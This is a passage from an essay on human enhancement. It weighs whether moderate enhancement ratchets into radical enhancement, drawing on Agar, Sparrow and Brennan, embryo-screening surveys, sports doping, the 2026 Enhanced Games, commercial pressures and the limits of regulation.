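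People would also need to recognise when a decision harmed them. They could do this without matching AI if they had advisers from independent sources, a right to see the reasons for a decision, and enough trained people to question the advisers and the reasons. Without such help, voters could keep every formal power but not know how to use it.

Rivals would also have to accept similar limits. A national law can bind two competing banks, as the fine binds Ana and Ben, but nobody can reliably fine a powerful state that hands its army to AI. States could still agree on limits if each could check what the others were doing, and if a state that cheated would gain less before the others noticed than it would lose once they responded.

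The limits would also have to come early, because a general strike can force a government to adopt them only while the economy still needs the strikers.

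## Whether moderate enhancement would be pushed on into radical enhancement

Limits on enhancement may also have to come early, because each step could be hard to reverse and could make the next one harder to refuse. Agar's position depends on people being able to stop near today's human range, and such a ratchet could carry them past it.

Moderate enhancement would be pushed on into radical enhancement only if people who would rather do without it felt they had to join in, and each round took people to a higher level than the last. Pressure to join in would not be enough by itself. If every adult in a country took the same mild stimulant, for example, nobody would be radically enhanced.

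### Three sources of pressure

Enhancement is defined relative to what is normal, which can change. If most people took a drug that improved memory, today's average memory would come to seem poor, and doctors might start to treat it. Medicine already treats height a little like this. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for otherwise healthy children among the shortest 1.2% for their age and sex. However tall children become, there will always be a shortest 1.2%. As the norm rises, an enhancement for one generation can therefore become a treatment for the next, and parents may find a treatment much harder to refuse.

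Positional competition can make people keep enhancing themselves even if they all dislike the result. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two lawyers who raced each other for clients, compete for a prize worth 3 that always goes to the abler lawyer, however small the difference. Neither would accept a radical change that left them 10 worse off to win 3. But either would accept a loss of 2 for a slight advantage, and would accept it again once the other had caught up. After five rounds each has lost 10 and neither is ahead.

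In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Robert Sparrow asks what would happen if enhancements improved as quickly as phones and cameras. People with the best enhancement of their year would soon face competitive pressure from younger people who had a better one. Most people's abilities now stay at their peak, relative to other people's, for 20 or 30 years. Sparrow thinks that period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties.

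Someone with an outdated exoskeleton could buy a new one, but nobody can go back and improve the embryo they grew from. Scar tissue from surgery may also rule out later upgrades, and some implants might work well only if a child's brain develops with them. An obsolete enhancement could even leave someone worse off than if they had never had it. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet, and whose implant stops working after the manufacturer closes.

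In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 would have better ones still, so parents would always have a reason to wait. When they stopped waiting, they would have a reason to choose the strongest enhancement available, since it would have to last their child a lifetime. Sparrow proposes that people agree to ban enhancements that cannot be updated. A parent might use such an enhancement if it were available and still prefer that nobody had the choice.

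All this assumes rapid progress, which Sparrow grants only for the sake of argument. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that the assumption is speculative, and *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) also calls for more realism. Danaher's *Embracing Human Obsolescence* agrees that supporters of enhancement need to address rapid obsolescence, but notes that even Sparrow does not consider it a decisive objection.

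So far, progress in embryo selection has been too slow to make anyone obsolete. Between 2019 and 2026, better scores added only about 4 IQ points to the gain from choosing among ten embryos, while ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average. Gene editing would also improve slowly, because researchers would have to wait for the children to grow up to learn how well a change had worked. Implants could become obsolete much sooner, since engineers can test a new model on adults within months.

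### Weak transhumanism

Cian Brennan thinks people could reach radical enhancement without the losses Agar fears, through what he calls "weak transhumanism". One generation takes a moderate step, of the kind Agar already accepts, and the new level of ability becomes normal. The next generation takes another moderate step from there. Eventually people have abilities that would be radical by today's standards, although no one has changed radically. Brennan attaches three caveats. As described earlier, each step must be moderate for the person who takes it, and researchers should measure the starting point at the age of two or later. People must also receive some of the enhancements before birth or in early childhood, because a child born after several rounds starts from the same unenhanced biology as anyone today. An adult who received all the accumulated improvements at once would change radically,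 but a newborn would not. If the improvements were heritable, later children would start with them.

Brennan also wants long gaps between steps, so that scientists can look for harm, and a democratic decision each time on whether to continue. He thinks that if the only enhancement available would change people radically, society should not use it. He allows an exception for people who want to catch up, such as someone who leaves an Amish-like community that has refused enhancement for generations. That person could make the whole jump after an assessment like those some countries require before voluntary euthanasia, because their old identity might not survive. Brennan admits that his plan will disappoint most transhumanists, since they probably would not live to benefit from it.

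The table shows what would happen if each generation gained 15 IQ points over the last, measured on today's scale. It assumes that scores follow a normal curve and stay as widely spread as they are now. The top of the present human range is 195, according to the earlier estimate.

| Generation | Average IQ on today's scale | Share of people above 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | About one person in the world |
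| First | 115 | 1 in 21 million |
| Third | 145 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Fifth | 175 | 1 in 11 |
| Seventh | 205 | 3 in 4 |

On average, children would score 15 points higher than their parents, slightly less than the typical gap between two strangers. After five generations the average would be 75 points above today's. That is still within the present human range, though only about one person in 3.5 million now scores that high. By then one person in 11 would score higher than anyone alive today, and two generations later most people would.

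If the first generation were born in 2030 and a new one followed every 30 years, the fifth would be born in 2150. At 5 points a generation, which is closer to what embryo selection can do now, the same gain would take fifteen generations, or more than 400 years. Weak transhumanism is too slow a response to AI that already outperforms people in some fields, though it may be a reasonable plan for humanity's distant future.

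### Whether Agar can object

Most of Agar's objections concern what happens to a person who changes radically, and nobody changes radically in Brennan's plan. Agar has already exempted children born with radical enhancements from these objections. His comparison with dementia doesn't support an objection to the plan, because it is about one person's loss.

Agar could still object on behalf of people who refuse enhancement. After five generations, they would live among people whose IQs were on average 75 points higher. Brennan replies that societies adopted the internet and mobile phones without waiting for everyone to agree. But going without a phone is mostly an inconvenience, whereas Agar fears that unenhanced people could lose their equal moral status.

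Agar could also point to a loss for humanity as a whole. People might one day care as little about human history as people today care about the lives of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species. Brennan accepts that this could happen, but answers that humanity would have chosen each step as an improvement and could have stopped if life was getting worse.

Agar's best answer is to fix the limit at today's human range. "Currently possible" would then always mean possible in the early twenty-first century, however able people later became. If the limit rose with each generation, it would always allow the next moderate step, so it could not prevent radical enhancement in the long run. A fixed limit would let parents raise a child's IQ to about 195 but no higher, even if most of the child's classmates were already close to that. Agar can justify choosing today's range because people now value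 friendships, novels and sciences that suit minds like theirs, and they can reasonably want their descendants to share them.

That is a good reason for people today to want the process to stop, but it may not persuade the fourth generation. They would have novels of their own, and Agar says that people should judge an enhancement by the values they have at the time. They might see the limit as an arbitrary rule made by less able ancestors. They might keep it anyway, as people keep many old constitutional rules, but Agar's argument would give them little reason to.

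Brennan's plan also depends on later generations being able to stop. A parliament could vote against the next step and then find that wealthy parents were getting it abroad, or that a rival country had gone ahead. Brennan expects long gaps between steps to keep society from coming to rely on enhancement. The gaps might do this if everyone kept to the schedule, but competition would give people a reason to break it.

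### What other people's choices do to parents

In January 2022, Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative US sample of 6,823 people to test whether people would be more willing to use a service if they thought it was popular (*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, 2023). They asked each participant about either embryo screening, gene editing of embryos, or a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. They told some participants that one in ten people in a similar position used the service, and told the rest that nine in ten did.

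Everyone was asked to assume that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, they were also asked to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of use | Increase when nine in ten others used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 4 points |
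| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 4 points |

The increases are statistically significant but small, given that the reported share of users rose by 80 percentage points. If people acted on their stated intentions and influenced one another only this much, the use of free embryo screening among IVF patients would settle at roughly 43%, because each group of new users would attract a much smaller one. The effect was about as large for an SAT course, so it seems to be ordinary conformity rather than a special pressure to enhance.

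Real competition might produce more pressure than the experiment did. Meyer and colleagues described the same gain however many others used the service, but the best colleges have a limited number of places. Suppose screening makes a child five-thirds as likely to get in as a similar unscreened child. If 90% of parents use it, a screened child's chance rises only from 3% to about 3.1%, while an unscreened child's falls to 1.9%. Parents who noticed that refusing would cut their child's chance by more than a third might be much more anxious to join in.

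The survey also suggests that more educated people would go first. People with at least a bachelor's degree gave themselves a 48% chance of using embryo screening, compared with 40% for everyone else. A reproductive technology can also become accepted quickly. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans objected to IVF, but in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60% supported it. This doesn't show that competition caused the change, since IVF mainly helps people who could not otherwise have children.

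### Stimulants and doping

Students' use of stimulants for studying shows that an enhancement can spread without becoming universal. Sean McCabe and colleagues analysed a 2001 survey of nearly 11,000 students at 119 American colleges. In the previous year, 4.1% had used prescription stimulants without a prescription, and the rate at individual colleges ranged from zero to 25%. Use was more common at colleges with more competitive admissions, which fits the idea that competition encourages it. But users had lower grades than other students, so many may have been trying to catch up, and some took the drugs for fun. If the benefit is as small as the trials suggest, students who abstain give up little, which may be why use did not spread further.

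In elite sport, tiny differences decide who wins, and the pressure seems to be much greater. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues questioned 2,167 athletes at two major competitions in 2011. Each athlete answered either a question about doping or a harmless one, chosen at random so that only the athlete knew which, and a "yes" therefore did not incriminate anyone. The researchers estimated from the proportion of yeses that 44% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics had doped in the past year, and 57% at the Pan-Arab Games. Ordinary drug tests at the same events caught 0.5% and 3.6%.

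Those estimates may be too high, because some athletes may have hurried through the questions or misunderstood them. A later review for the World Anti-Doping Agency found estimates from 0% to 73%, most of them under 5%. Even so, doping has spread despite a ban, but it has not taken athletes far beyond the human range, since a champion who dopes still wins by fractions of a second.

Enhancement has gone further in professional bodybuilding, where drug testing is rare and judges have long rewarded size. The winner of its main contest, Mr Olympia, weighed about 107 kilograms in the mid-1970s and about 130 in 2003. Better training and nutrition explain part of the increase, and body weight is not an ability in the way that intelligence is. But the comparison suggests that people may go much further when they don't have to hide what they take.

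### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, allowed performance-enhancing drugs. The winner of each event received $250,000, and anyone who broke a world record received another $1 million. Farrant (2026), in *Inside the Enhanced Games*, reports that of the athletes who took drugs, 91% used testosterone, 79% human growth hormone, 62% stimulants such as Adderall, and 41% EPO, which increases endurance. They had eight weeks to prepare.

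Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50-metre freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds (about 0.3 per cent) faster than the official record, wearing a swimsuit that official competitions ban. According to Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026), the 42 athletes set 13 personal bests, and three of the winners said they had not taken drugs. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, which would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final.

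Drugs therefore did not make up for differences in talent, at least over eight weeks. But the Games were a poor experiment. Few of the world's best athletes took part, the organisers did not assign drugs at random, and nobody can separate the effect of Gkolomeev's drugs from the effect of his suit. The Games also can't show how athletes behave when they suspect a rival of secret doping, because everyone knew drugs were allowed.

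The reception was mostly scornful. LBC (2026) quotes Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, as saying that nobody in athletics takes the Games seriously. Sky Sports reported that Cameron McEvoy, who holds the official freestyle record, responded to Gkolomeev's time with "Seriously?! That's all you got!" Enhanced Group, the company behind the event, said about 250,000 people watched live. Its shares closed at $9.70 on 8 May, when it went public, but were trading at $5.36 soon after the Games. In September Enhanced Group (2026) announced that its board had approved a plan to merge every ten shares into one.

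Some athletes were more interested. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports that eight national-team swimmers, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked Armstrong how they could enter the next Games. Armstrong had won the 50-metre backstroke and said he was drug-free, so the swimmers may have wanted the prize money without the drugs. But if enough good athletes enter for the money, those who compete without drugs may eventually stop winning.

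### Enhancement capitalism

Enhanced Group also sells performance and longevity products to the public. Agar thinks business interests of this kind are increasingly driving enhancement. In the University of Waikato's *Will the decline of Surveillance Capitalism herald a new era* (2023), he predicts that if governments restrict targeted advertising, investors may turn from collecting people's data to selling them enhancements. He calls this "enhancement capitalism". His examples include drugs that people can already buy online to improve their thinking, and brain implants.

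Agar worries that customers trust technology companies too easily. It could take decades to discover that a treatment sold as life-extending did nothing, and by then the sellers would be rich. His web page *Ecce Enhancement Capitalism!* lists two essays from 2022 with blunter titles. In one title he accuses the technology industry of having "co-opted" the philosophical debate about enhancement, and in the other he calls it a problem when philosophers of enhancement "follow the money".

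The profit motive for selling enhancements does not affect how strong an argument such as Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is. But some people promote both the ideas and the products. Peter Thiel, whom the Center for Genetics and Society describes as a vocal advocate of transhumanism, has also invested in the Enhanced Games.

Companies can strengthen all three sources of pressure. They can advertise an enhancement as normal, warn customers that rivals already have it, and release a better version every year. This can work even if the product is useless, because people will compete to have it as long as they believe it works. A useless product could spread and waste a great deal of money, but it would not bring anyone closer to radical enhancement. An implant that worked would be more dangerous. Agar imagines advertising that bypasses the judgement of the implant's owner and acts directly on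 the brain's emotional centres. A company that could do that could sell customers the next model without making them afraid of falling behind rivals.

### What could hold a limit

Anti-doping rules are the oldest serious attempt to limit enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Agency writes the code, while sports federations and national agencies test athletes and ban offenders. Laboratories test blood and urine for known drugs and track each athlete's blood values for suspicious changes. Athletes can evade this by taking small doses that soon become undetectable, or by training in remote places that testers rarely visit. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times before the US Anti-Doping Agency exposed his doping, largely through the testimony of former teammates. Governments can also cheat, as at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where Russian officials passed tainted urine samples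 through a hole in the laboratory wall and replaced them with clean ones.

The rules still seem to have reduced how far athletes go with doping. In 1987, when testing outside competitions was much weaker, the women's shot put record reached 22.63 metres. The winner at the 2024 Olympics threw 20.00 metres. The end of state doping programmes in Eastern Europe probably explains some of the difference, but the decline is rare evidence that people can cut back on enhancement after it has escalated. Federations also have a powerful penalty, because an athlete who wants an Olympic medal has to compete under their rules. In 2025, World Aquatics made people who take part in events that embrace doping ineligible for its own events. A law firm or university that wanted to limit its rivals' drug use would have no comparable penalty.

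Bans on heritable gene editing are legally binding. Meyer and colleagues cite a count of about 70 countries that do not permit it. After He Jiankui edited the embryos of three children in China, a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. But the experiment became widely known only when journalists and then He himself made it public, and the authorities had not caught him through routine checks. Comparing a child's DNA with both parents' DNA could probably reveal a large number of edits, but health services do not test babies this way.

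People can also go abroad. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced the birth of a boy through a procedure that American regulators did not allow. The boy's mother had gone to Mexico to receive an embryo containing a donor's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up that wants to edit embryos to prevent disease, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Once an edited child is born, punishing the doctor cannot undo the change, and the child may pass it on.

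Rules on embryo screening vary much more. In the United States, no federal law stops parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence, but the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has said that polygenic screening is not yet suitable for clinical use (Medical Xpress, 2024). In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority lets the clinics it licenses test embryos for serious inherited conditions, but not select them for intelligence.

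The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were getting round Britain's limits on embryo selection by asking clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States, which ranked the embryos for traits including IQ. The embryos never left Britain. Nobody could detect the selection from the child's DNA, because all of it came from the parents in the ordinary way. A regulator could inspect the clinic's records, but parents can give another reason for preferring a particular embryo. Price is a stronger barrier for now, but it will weaken if screening becomes cheaper.

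The main international text on brain devices is the recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that UNESCO adopted in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity, and calls for explicit consent. It is not binding, so each government decides whether to turn it into law and enforce it.

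A scan can easily find an implant, and the surgeon and manufacturer will normally have records of it. Detecting what the implant's software does, or whether someone wears a headset at home, is much harder. People could also travel to a country that allowed the operation. Visitors to Próspera, a zone on a Honduran island with its own business rules, have been able to pay about $25,000 for an experimental gene therapy that its maker hoped would build muscle and slow ageing.

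None of these rules sets a maximum level of ability, as Agar's limit would. In 2016, however, bodybuilding's organisers introduced something similar, a division with a maximum weight for each height. This discourages competitors from becoming ever larger, whatever they take. Officials can enforce it by weighing competitors, but a maximum IQ would be far harder to enforce because anyone can deliberately answer questions wrongly.

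### When a ratchet is likely

Moderate enhancement is most likely to escalate step by step into radical enhancement when the gains are mainly positional, use is hard to detect, and each step involves little expense, risk or disruption to a person's life. With positional gains, people lose by standing still and want another step as soon as their rivals catch up. If use can't be detected, even people who would gladly keep to an agreement have reason to suspect that others are breaking it. And if each step is easy to take, people may never face a decision large enough to make them consider how far they want to go.

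Study drugs are cheap and hard to detect, but their effects on healthy people are too small to take them far towards radical enhancement. Embryo selection is almost impossible to detect and could bring a positional advantage, but it is expensive and each round takes a generation. Uploading would be a single enormous change, so anyone considering it would know what they were being asked to give up.

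Brain implants could become the most dangerous case if they ever gave healthy people a real advantage. The initial surgery would be expensive, easy to detect and hard to take lightly. A company could then improve the implant through software updates that might cost almost nothing and that nobody else could see. Regulators would therefore have their best chance to set a limit before the operation, when the patient and the surgeon still need permission.
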